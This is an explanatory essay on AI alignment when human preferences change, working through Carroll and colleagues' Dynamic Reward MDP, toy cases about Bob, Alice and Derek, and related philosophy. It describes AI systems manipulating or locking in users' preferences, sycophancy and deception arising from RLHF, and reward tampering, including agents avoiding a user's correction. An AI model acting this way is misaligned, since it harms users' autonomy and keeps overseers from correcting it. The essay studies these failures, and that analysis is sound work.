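# Does every choice of when to evaluate an AI's reward favour one temporal self?

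## What the claim says and the model used to state it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. A common method is to learn a model of someone's preferences, called a reward function, and then train the system to score as highly on it as possible. This method assumes that there is one set of preferences to learn, but people's preferences change, and a system that someone uses every day can help change them. The designer then has to decide whether to judge the system's conduct by the preferences the person started with, the ones they have at the moment, the ones they end up with, or some mixture.

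The claim is that any time a designer chooses for evaluating an AI's reward favours one of the person's temporal selves over the others, usually without anyone saying so. A temporal self is a person as they are at one time, with the preferences they have then. The term does not imply that a human life contains several persons.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally and introduces it with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. Refusing would honour what Alice first asked for, while ordering the food would respect the autonomy of the Alice who is asking now.

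In a second version of the story, the designers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content and endorses how she got there, but the Alice who made the original request would have found the outcome horrifying. This version is harder because the assistant helps determine which Alice will judge it, rather than just responding to a change of mind. A committee reconciling several people's wishes does not usually face this difficulty, because its decisions do not create its own voting members.

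### Decisions with a fixed reward

The standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function assigns each step a number. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

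A policy is a complete rule of conduct, one that fixes what the agent does in every state it might encounter. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps that count. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. The total is an expected value because chance may affect what follows from an action. With a single $R$, "the best policy" is well defined, except when policies tie.

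### Adding a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues extend this model to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states and actions and adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person may be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ consists of whatever in the person affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. It represents a temporal self in the model. The transition function now covers both the world and the person, so an action can change the next $\theta$ as well as the next state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which replaces the single reward function of the original model.

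Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ practically, as the reward function produced by applying the best available technique for learning rewards from human feedback to the person while they are in state $\theta$. This makes the notion usable, but it also includes many changes that few people would call a change of values. Someone who wants no breakfast because they have just eaten would have a new reward function unless the technique could separate appetite from preference. Carroll and colleagues think such cases generally should not count, but they leave the model neutral on this point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who merely learn more about what they want from people whose informed preferences themselves shift, through drift, choice or transformation. Only the second kind of change raises the question of whose view should prevail.

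Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in some other cognitive state. For example, a patient can have firm views today about how the nurses should treat her when she is delirious, and she may also have firm views about that treatment during her delirium. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total when $R_\theta$ scores the whole course of events. In the formula for the expected total given above, $R_\theta$ replaces $R$, and $\theta$ stays the same at every step, even if the person's cognitive state changes.

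A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. A state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. Preferences can change without creating ambiguity. If a man's taste in music changes completely but every version of him wants his tax return filed on time, a single policy for a tax assistant can be optimal for all of them.

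Where there is ambiguity, the designer has to choose an objective. The kind of objective at issue is a reward-timing objective, a rule that fixes which cognitive state's reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once this choice is made, the DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP, provided that the state may carry a record of everything that has happened so far. So the optimisation itself is familiar; what the mathematics leaves open is the choice of objective. (Writing $\theta$ into the description of the state does not remove the choice, they argue, because a single reward function would still need a rule for which $\theta$ to consult.)

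To define when an AI system changes someone, Carroll and colleagues use a baseline called the inaction policy, which always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, $(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, that results from inaction. A policy influences the person's reward function if it leads to any other distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward function.

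This definition does not depend on motive. It includes changes to the person's preferences that are side effects of pursuing an unrelated goal, whereas Everitt and colleagues speak of an instrumental goal only where causing the change would raise the agent's reward. However, an objective does not meet the definition if even one optimal policy leaves the person's preferences to evolve as they would under inaction. That baseline can be hard to choose. A recommender system has no obvious way of doing nothing, since any feed shows people something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

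### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their central example concerns Bob, who uses a system that can, at each step, either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. Doing nothing leaves him in his natural state, or returns him to it if he has left it. In his natural state, Bob scores a step of doing nothing at 10 and a step of exposure at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and exposure at 100. Each Bob applies his scores to every step, including those when Bob is in the other state, so natural Bob wants the system to do nothing even at steps when he would be a conspiracy theorist.

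Over three steps the totals are these:

| Who evaluates | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |

Doing nothing is the best policy according to natural Bob, and constant influence is the best according to influenced Bob, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Mixed policies do not resolve the ambiguity, because each step that the system switches from inaction to influence lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. Influencing once, for example, yields −80 for natural Bob and −100 for influenced Bob, and influencing twice yields −190 and 100. Objectives that differ only in whose scores they count can therefore have opposite optimal policies.

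Bob starts in his natural state, so his natural reward evolution is to stay there for all three steps. Under constant influence, he is in his natural state at the first step and influenced at the second and third. An objective therefore has an influence incentive if constant influence is its only optimal policy.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the numbers. If influenced Bob had scored inaction at 101 instead of −100, the two Bobs would agree on what the system should do, even though only one of them enjoys conspiracy theories. They defend their figures as values a person in each state might plausibly report if asked to rate every possible step. That defence is reasonable for a toy example meant to prove that such conflicts can arise. The example doesn't show how often they arise among real users, which is an empirical question.

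### The argument

With the model in place, the argument for the claim goes as follows.

1. People's evaluations of an AI system's conduct change over time, and the system's conduct can change them.
2. An objective that ranks policies must specify which cognitive state's reward function, or which combination of them, scores each step.
3. In some cases no policy is best by the lights of every cognitive state the person could reach.
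4. In those cases, whatever policy the objective selects, at least one temporal self could have had a better one.
5. Nothing in the preferences themselves settles which self should bear that loss.
6. Therefore every objective favours one temporal self over the others, and the designer, knowingly or not, has chosen which.

The first premise is hard to deny over long periods. Carroll and colleagues ask the reader to imagine running the same reward-learning procedure on the same person eighty years apart. Yet designers tend to proceed as if this premise were false. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that most systems that their makers call adaptive to human values do not track how those values change over time. The second premise is close to a truism about objectives of this form. Bob's case shows that the third is at least possible, and the fourth follows from the third.

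The remaining premise, premise 5, is disputed. Anyone who thinks a person has a true good behind their changing preferences will reject it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for instance, assumes that a person has a true experienced well-being over a whole course of events, which an AI system can estimate only imperfectly. It then uses meta-preferences to limit which policies the system may follow, including how far it may shift what someone wants or believes. A different objection is to the talk of selves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that dividing someone into time-slices and weighing the slices against one another ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

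The conclusion is also stronger than anything Carroll and colleagues assert. They compare eight objectives, find fault with every one, and infer that "a straightforward solution to the problems of changing preferences may not exist". They apply the label "privileged reward" to only one of the eight, the objective that picks out a single reward function as correct. To get from their finding to the claim that every objective privileges one self, one has to define "privileges", which can mean at least four things.

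### Four meanings of "privileges one self"

It might mean that one self is a dictator. In social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision, a dictator is a group member whose strict preference always becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer. Dictatorship is a property of a rule across all the cases it might face, so nobody can detect it from one verdict. Suppose a designer adds up both Bobs' totals. This assumes intertemporal comparability, meaning that strengths of preference at different times of one life can be measured on a common scale. Constant influence then comes to 0 and inaction to −270, so influenced Bob gets his way. But if influenced Bob felt less strongly, and scored inaction at −10 and constant influence at 10 instead of −100 and 100, inaction would come to 0 and constant influence to −270. Natural Bob would then get his way under the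 same rule, so neither Bob is a dictator.

Or it might mean that the selves get unequal weight. Some objectives plainly do this, such as one that uses only the person's initial preferences and gives every later self a weight of zero. The sum of the two Bobs' totals does not appear to, since each Bob's points count the same, yet it gives natural Bob −300 when he could have had 30. So a self can lose badly even under a rule that weights all selves equally.

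A third possibility is that some self does worse than it could have done. This is premise 4, and it is true in every ambiguous case, but we can show that without investigating objectives. Let $V_\theta$ be the highest expected total that any policy can achieve, as judged by $\theta$. By definition, a case is normatively ambiguous when no policy achieves $V_\theta$ for every reachable $\theta$ at once, so every policy falls short of $V_\theta$ for at least one reachable $\theta$. This holds however the policy was chosen, whether by lottery or by a perfectly impartial judge. In the same way, when two friends with different favourite restaurants choose one to eat at together, at least one of them doesn't get their favourite.

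This shortfall also does not, by itself, show favouritism. It may be tiny, and no other self need benefit from it. If the system influences Bob exactly once, natural Bob gets −80 instead of 30 and influenced Bob gets −100 instead of 300, so both fall short of their best. A critic who shows only that an objective leaves some self worse off than it might have been has restated the definition of ambiguity.

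The last meaning is that the designer must supply a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues do argue for this, using a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100; energised Diana scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100. Apart from the names, this case is identical to Bob's. Many people would nonetheless side with natural Bob and with energised Diana. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right, because it must treat them alike.

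One objection is that the model leaves out facts that might distinguish Bob from Diana, such as deception or the person's considered view of how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues grant that their result depends partly on an incomplete description. They answer that in practice nobody will manage to elicit and represent everything relevant, so a learning procedure could quite plausibly return near-identical numbers for cases that deserve opposite treatment. That seems right, and it is a good reason to think that a designer cannot work out the correct objective from the rewards alone. But it does not follow that every judgement the designer might add is as partial as any other, or that the judgement must consist in favouring one self. Someone who rules out deceiving Bob, for example, has made a value judgement about methods, and might do so without first deciding which of Bob's selves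 to favour.

### Where the question came from

The question of which reward function should judge an agent's conduct arose before anyone in this line of work applied it to human preferences. Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding them for what they do, and a capable agent might find it easier to interfere with the source of the reward than to carry out the task, a problem called reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it by adding switches to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The switches set the reward for each object. They start in the wrong position, so the agent gets reward for rocks when its user wants diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects the error. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will go on to receive sets the switches so that both objects give reward, then collects both.

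One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. If $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at time $t$, and the agent makes its plan at time $k$, the quantity to maximise changes from $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ to $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, where both sums run over the steps after $k$. Under certain assumptions, the agent then has no reason to give itself a more generous reward function, because doing so would not increase its reward as measured by the present one.

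An agent may still have a reason to protect its current reward function. If it foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user's square so that it can keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions does not avoid the user or touch the switches. The choice between these designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it, and Everitt and colleagues do not call either better in general.

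Alice's assistant faces a question of the same form, but her case has no intended reward function to settle it. On the grid, the user wants diamonds, so an observer can tell which setting of the switches is the mistake. Carroll and colleagues moved the question from the agent's reward function to the person's, where a later version may be an error, an improvement or simply a change. They also connect it to an older discussion in philosophy, particularly Derek Parfit's argument in the 1980s that nobody can evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation comes from a moment within it. The link to reward tampering is closer still. An assistant that keeps revising its plan, each time judging the future by the person's preferences at that moment, follows what Carroll and colleagues call essentially the same procedure as the agent that plans as though its present reward function would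 last. They classify this procedure as a version of their initial-reward objective.

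## Initial and final reward, where one self judges everything

The initial-reward objective scores every step by the reward function the person has at the start, in cognitive state $\theta_0$. The best policy is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

The final-reward objective replaces $\theta_0$ with $\theta_H$, the cognitive state the person is in after the system's last action:

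$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

In both formulas, the subscript on $R$ is the same at every step, so a single self scores the whole course of events.

Under initial reward, this self is a dictator in the strict sense. If $\theta_0$ gives one policy a higher expected total than another, the objective ranks that policy higher. Changing the other selves' scores cannot reverse the ranking, because the formula does not include them.

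Final reward is less simple, because the policy affects who the final self will be. Within any one course of events, only the final self's scores count. But two policies may produce different final selves, and the objective then compares the score each policy gets from the self it produced.

Final reward can select a policy that no self prefers. In the altered version of Bob's case, influenced Bob scores inaction at 101 and exposure to conspiracy theories at 100, so both Bobs want the system to do nothing. Over three steps, constant inaction leaves natural Bob as the judge, and he gives it 30. Doing nothing twice and then exposing him at the last step leaves influenced Bob as the judge, and he gives it 101 + 101 + 100 = 302. Final reward therefore selects the second policy, even though both Bobs score constant inaction higher. Natural Bob gives it 30, against −80 for the selected policy,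 and influenced Bob gives it 303, against 302. So although the final self alone scores each course of events, its preferences don't always determine which one is chosen.

With the original numbers, the two objectives select these policies over three steps:

| Bob's starting state | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Always do nothing (3 × 10 = 30, against 3 × −100 = −300) | Always influence (3 × 100 = 300, against 3 × 10 = 30) |
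| Influenced | Always influence (3 × 100 = 300, against 3 × −100 = −300) | Always influence (3 × 100 = 300, against 3 × 10 = 30) |

Under initial reward, the evaluation depends entirely on Bob's starting state, which has no effect under final reward. In the final-reward column, the 300 is influenced Bob's evaluation and the 30 is natural Bob's, because each policy leads to a different Bob, who then evaluates it.

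### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues argue that a system optimising initial reward can still have reason to manipulate a person, even though the person's later preferences count for nothing. One reason appears in the case where Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. He would return to his natural state by the next step if the system left him alone, but it keeps showing him conspiracy theories because his initial self wanted them at every step. If chance returned him to his natural state anyway, the system would influence him again, whatever he then said.

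They call this reward lock-in, because the system unnaturally keeps someone in a particular reward function. The term comes from discussions of whether advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society, but here it applies to one person using one system. Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn a model of what a user called Charlie currently wants, and train the chatbot on simulated conversations to score highly on that model over the long run. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later.

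A system can also lock someone in by keeping experiences from them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a human player in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. The player's enjoyment of putting onions in pots is $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and their enjoyment of delivering plates of soup is $1-\theta$. Doing either task makes them like it more, because each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and each plate halves it. A player who starts at $\theta = 0$ cares only about plates and the score, but one onion would move them to ½. So the robot has a reason to stop this player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would be easy and would raise the score. The player then never discovers that they could enjoy it.

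Relearning the reward model from time to time does not help the Bob who started out influenced. When the developers ask him again what he wants, he is still a conspiracy theorist because the system has kept him one. He asks for more conspiracy theories, and the new model matches the old. Relearning can correct the model only if the person has changed since the last round, and under lock-in the system's policy prevents that change.

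### The writer's curse

Initial reward can also have the opposite effect and move someone away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues' "writer's curse" adapts an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

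According to the ambitious Derek, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it. The policy succeeds, but Derek changes and now scores every step of life as a poet at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because its objective counts only his earlier self's scores. After ten such steps, the scores he gives at the time add up to −100.

Initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward, in which Derek scores each moment as he lives it. Suppose the unhappy Derek scores each step at $-N$. Since $N$ does not appear in $R_{\theta_0}$, the assistant's best policy is the same whether $N$ is 10 or 10 million, but the real-time total falls by $N$ at every step after the first.

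Another example from Carroll and colleagues gives scores for both selves. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims to, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. The system can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. If it persuades him to aim for three units, he will drink two, which his original self scores at 0. But his new self, who wants three units and worries about dehydration, scores drinking two at −5. Carroll and colleagues admit that this story is less plausible than Derek's, but it shows clearly how the original self can get what he wants only by becoming someone who is dissatisfied with it.

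Retraining would help Derek more than it helps Bob. If the assistant relearned his preferences and replanned at every step, it would stop encouraging him once he disliked being a poet. But if leaving him alone revived his ambition, the assistant would start encouraging him again, and Derek would alternate between wanting to write and wishing he had never begun.

Carroll and colleagues object that the assistant keeps Derek unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. Someone might reply that Derek knew poetry would make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and that an artist can reasonably prefer good work to a pleasant life. That is a fair reply to anyone who measures a life by momentary satisfaction, and Carroll and colleagues accept that real-time reward has limitations as a measure. But it doesn't answer their objection, because Derek, unlike an artist who suffers for work he still values,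 no longer has the goal.

### Does the present self have special authority?

Some philosophers think that a person should decide what to do by the preferences they have at that moment, a view Parfit called the present-aim theory. He contrasted it with the self-interest theory, on which a rational person does whatever will be best for them over their whole life. He argued that the self-interest theory is only half relative, because it allows people to give their own interests more weight than other people's but requires them to give their future interests as much weight as their present ones. If a person can reasonably ask why they should care about what someone else wants, they can also ask why they should care now about what they will want later.

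The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a related view called time-slice rationality. He holds that what someone can rationally think or do at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time. Their past and future attitudes matter in the same way as other people's attitudes do. One attraction of the view is that we can say what is rational without first solving the puzzles of personal identity.

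Carroll and colleagues say that the present-aim theory seems broadly equivalent to initial reward, but that this may hold only if the system keeps replanning. Replanning matters because, under the present-aim theory, people should act on the preferences they have at the time. Without replanning, initial reward has the system act at midnight on preferences from noon, which are by then past and have no special authority under the theory. Time-slice rationality gives even less support for acting on past preferences. If Derek's earlier self counts as another person, then that self's wish for Derek to write poetry gives Derek no more reason to continue than an ambitious parent's wishes would.

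An assistant's situation also differs from that of a person choosing for themselves. A person has to deliberate from their present standpoint, because it is the only one they occupy. The assistant occupies none of Derek's standpoints, though it may have records of what he used to want and predictions of what he will want. Its designer therefore needs a reason for choosing among those standpoints, and theories of individual rationality were never meant to supply one. These theories can explain why it was rational for Alice to tell her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, but they don't settle whether the assistant should still refuse when she changes her mind.

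The assistant can also enforce an early preference far more effectively than most people can. Someone who resolves on Monday to eat well still has to follow through on Friday, when their preferences may have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, as long as the person can't switch it off.

### The Russian nobleman

It is sometimes reasonable to let an early self bind a later one. In one of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think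 that he no longer exists and that her husband is a corrupted later self. When he does ask, in middle age, she may reasonably think that the promise still binds her, because she made it to the young man and the older one cannot release her from it.

This case is closer to the assistant's problem than the present-aim theory is, because the wife is a third party who must decide which of her husband's selves to obey. But her refusal seems defensible largely because the young man foresaw a particular change, asked her to resist it, and limited the promise to a single document. Initial reward requires none of this. Whichever self was present when the developers collected their data binds the later self on every matter. Few people would want their taste in music at twenty to determine what a system plays them at fifty.

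In a DR-MDP, the first self may not even be able to defer to later ones, because $R_{\theta_0}$ scores states and actions and does not take the person's later cognitive state as an input. An early Bob who wanted the system to follow his later preferences, whatever they turned out to be, could express this only if the state of the world revealed them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent preferences about changes of preference, and they suggest letting reward functions score such changes. Initial reward would then bind later selves only as far as the first self decided, much as the nobleman's promise does.

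Our sympathy for the young nobleman may also have little to do with his coming first. A young reactionary might make his wife promise never to let him give his land away, then become a socialist at fifty. The promise has the same form, but many people who would want the nobleman's wife to keep her word would want the reactionary's wife to break hers. If they are right, our sympathy in Parfit's case depends largely on the quality of the ideals and rather little on their timing.

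### Hindsight and the manufactured judge

Final reward is attractive because people often learn only afterwards what was good for them. A student may resent a demanding teacher in October and be grateful in June. Carroll and colleagues reason that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time, so a retrospective evaluation should be the best one. In one of their examples, a recommender system can show users either ordinary news or clickbait, which they enjoy at first but which makes them lose faith in the recommendations. Over a short horizon, optimising initial reward leads the system to show clickbait, while optimising final reward gives the better result, ordinary news.

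Hindsight is valuable when the later self has learned something, but the formula does not distinguish learning from any other kind of change. A system can raise its score either by doing what the final self will approve of or by changing the person so that the final self approves of what it did. In Bob's case, this takes only one step. If the system does nothing, natural Bob scores inaction at 10. If it exposes him, influenced Bob scores exposure at 100, so final reward selects exposure even though Bob would have scored it at −100 beforehand. Shortening the horizon can prevent manipulation that raises reward only later, but it does not help here, because influenced Bob is the one scoring as soon as the system has acted.

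The kitchen robot is a less sinister example. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can enjoy the game more than one who loves plates. A robot trained on final reward could therefore block the plates until the player gave up and switched to onions.

In Derek's case, the best policy under final reward is to encourage him to write at every step except the last, and then to do nothing. That makes sense if leaving him alone restores his ambition before the final evaluation. The Derek who then evaluates his career has always wanted to be a poet, and he approves of it even though an earlier Derek hated it.

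### The "as judged by themselves" test

A similar problem arises in public policy. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option without removing the others, such as listing the healthier dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off for it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that this "as judged by themselves" test is hypothetical, because it concerns what people would say if they had all the relevant evidence, time to reflect, and no biases or limits on their reasoning.

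These conditions make the test more demanding than final reward, which uses influenced Bob's scores as they are. If he approves of conspiracy theories only because he believes them, he would probably stop approving once he had all the evidence.

However, evidence does not undo a change of values. L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this objection, and Pettigrew illustrates it by imagining himself deciding whether to adopt a child. He now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will bond with the child and value parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 4. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad that it did, and he need not have any false beliefs, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has steered him away from what he wanted, and he approves only because adopting changed his values.

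The same weakness affects what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Expecting to be glad afterwards seems a good enough reason to leave a warm sofa for a run. But in another example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. She can predict this with confidence, but it still seems a bad reason not to wait.

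Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would rule out the adoption nudge, because the man prefers to be child-free beforehand. Pettigrew uses a second version of the case to show that this requirement is still inadequate. In this version, the man initially values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, and adopting would lower these values to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge passes, even though it replaces a life he would have gone on valuing at 120 with one he values at 12.

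Final reward gives the better answer in this second version. It compares the 12 that the parent gives his life with the 120 that the child-free man gives his, and so leaves the man child-free. The test never makes this comparison, because it uses only each self's own ranking of the two lives. But this comparison requires assuming intertemporal comparability, and in the first version the same method compares 128 with 12 and recommends the nudge.

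Pettigrew still requires approval before and after the nudge, but he applies this test to a weighted average of what the person's different selves value. This rules out the nudge in the second version. With his illustrative weights, it permits the nudge in the first, even though he introduced that case as one the original test seemed to get wrong. His reply therefore concedes something to hindsight, because a future self's enthusiasm can justify bringing that self about if it is strong enough and the present self gives that future self some weight.

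Pettigrew is less permissive about people who have not yet decided how much their future selves should count, but who would decide in favour of staying child-free if they considered it. It is hard to say that nudging them into parenthood violates their autonomy, since on some accounts autonomy requires only that people endorse, on reflection, their ends and how they acquired them, as the new parent does. He thinks the nudge is wrong because a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, should not shape that person's ends. The same reasoning applies to final reward. A student's gratitude in June and Bob's approval are both judgements by a later self, so their timing cannot be what makes influencing Bob wrong. The two cases differ in how the later self came to exist, which is not part of the formula for final reward.

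### Which training methods resemble these objectives

Developers do not usually write $\theta_0$ or $\theta_H$ into a training objective, so whether either formula describes a real system depends on who gave the feedback and when. Carroll and colleagues liken initial reward to reward modelling, the common two-phase method of learning a reward function and then training a system on it. If developers learn the function once, at the start, and then optimise it over long interactions, the user's initial self judges everything that follows, as with Charlie's chatbot. This is only one interpretation of reward modelling, because feedback collected at other times could make the same two phases resemble almost any of the other objectives.

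Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards the responses that human annotators prefer. An annotator reads a whole response before judging it, so the response can influence the annotator first. Without precautions, training may then favour whatever persuades the annotator, including flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient information. They suggest that sycophancy and deception in language models can be understood in this way, though experiments are needed to measure how much hindsight changes people's ratings.

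This comparison depends on how one divides time into steps. Standard RLHF matches final reward only if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate step and the annotator's preferences change as they read. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. It also requires every annotator to return to the same starting state before reading each new response. If a step is a whole turn of conversation instead, standard RLHF rewards only the next response, and they classify it as myopic reward, so the same training run can count as either objective. An earlier form of RLHF, in which people compared clips of a system's behaviour, resembles final reward only if the clips cover the whole course of events.

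Their appendix also makes three general assumptions. The state the system observes must contain enough information to determine the cognitive state of the person giving feedback. Different people's cognitive states must change according to the same rules. Training must cover the range of people and situations the system will encounter. The first assumption is fairly plausible for a recommender system with a long record of someone's behaviour. It is much less plausible for annotators who judge a model's conversations with other people, since a transcript may reveal little about the annotator. Training on annotators' judgements also gives the system a direct incentive to influence the annotator, who may never be its user.

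Where these assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect the learned reward function to mix evaluations from many people in many cognitive states. They compare this to their privileged-reward objective, with a judge that may not match any state a real person could reach. They doubt that such an unplanned mixture would strike the right balance between selves, and they think their neater comparisons probably favour existing methods. A designer who uses such a mixture has implicitly decided whose evaluations count, but the choice may not favour any particular temporal self.

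## Real-time and myopic reward, where each self judges its own moment

Initial and final reward each give one self the whole course of events to judge. The real-time objective divides the work, scoring each step by the reward function the person has at that step. The best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

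The subscript on $R$ now changes from one step to the next. The intuition behind this objective, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that the view that matters is the one a person holds while living through the moment. They warn that this intuition may be flawed.

To see how the scoring works, suppose the system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories at all three steps, so he is natural Bob at step 1 and influenced Bob at steps 2 and 3.

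| Who evaluates | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | **−100** | −100 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | **100** | **100** |

Initial reward is the sum of the top row, and final reward is the sum of the bottom row. Real-time reward is the sum of the bold entries, one from each column, which is 100.

Neither Bob is a dictator under this rule. Each has sole authority over the steps at which he is present, but either can lose overall. With these numbers, constant inaction scores only 30, so the system influences Bob and natural Bob loses. If influenced Bob scored exposure at 60 instead of 100, he would still prefer constant influence to everything else, but its real-time total would fall to 20 and the system would do nothing.

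Deciding which moments belong to which self takes a convention, because a step that changes Bob begins with one Bob and ends with another. The formula assigns the step to the Bob at its start, so the first exposure loses 100 points. If the Bob at its end scored the step instead, the first exposure would gain 100 points, and influencing him would be optimal even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues notice this choice when they discuss models that write $\theta$ into the state. They think real-time reward is the most straightforward reading of such a model, though it arbitrarily ignores $\theta_{t+1}$. A designer could therefore adopt the real-time objective and its convention without having considered any other.

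### Preferences about later times

Real-time reward leaves out what the moral philosopher R. M. Hare called now-for-then preferences. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguishes these preferences, which are what I want now for a later time, from what I want now for the present (now-for-now) and what I will want at a later time for that time (then-for-then). Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that everyone should have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Under this requirement, now-for-then preferences carry no independent weight.

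Real-time reward ignores each self's preferences about steps he doesn't live through. Natural Bob's total of −300 for constant influence consists of −100 for the step he lives through and −200 for the two he doesn't, and the formula counts only the −100. It also ignores influenced Bob's approval of the first step, which is a preference about the past.

Alice's original request was entirely now-for-then, because she wanted the assistant to refuse her unhealthy food at times when she would be asking for it. Under real-time reward, that request has no weight once she has changed her mind. A patient's advance decision about how nurses should treat her during a delirium also has no weight, since only the delirious patient scores those steps.

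Some now-for-then preferences deserve little weight. A fifty-year-old need not follow the firm views they held as a teenager about how fifty-year-olds should dress. But a rule that discards all such preferences needs a general reason, and Hajdin remarks that Hare's requirement can easily look ad hoc. He also considers an account on which these preferences are ill-formed, and suggests it would be more plausible if genuine ones were extremely rare and most apparent cases expressed some other preference. Someone who dreads a future change, for example, might mainly want to stop feeling the dread now. But Alice asked for something to happen later, and feeling better when she asked would not have given her what she wanted.

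*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) gives a better reason. It considers someone deciding whether to marry, who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. Bykvist concludes that what you prudentially ought to do doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. On this view, natural Bob's opinion of life as a conspiracy theorist shouldn't count against that life if Bob goes on to lead it.

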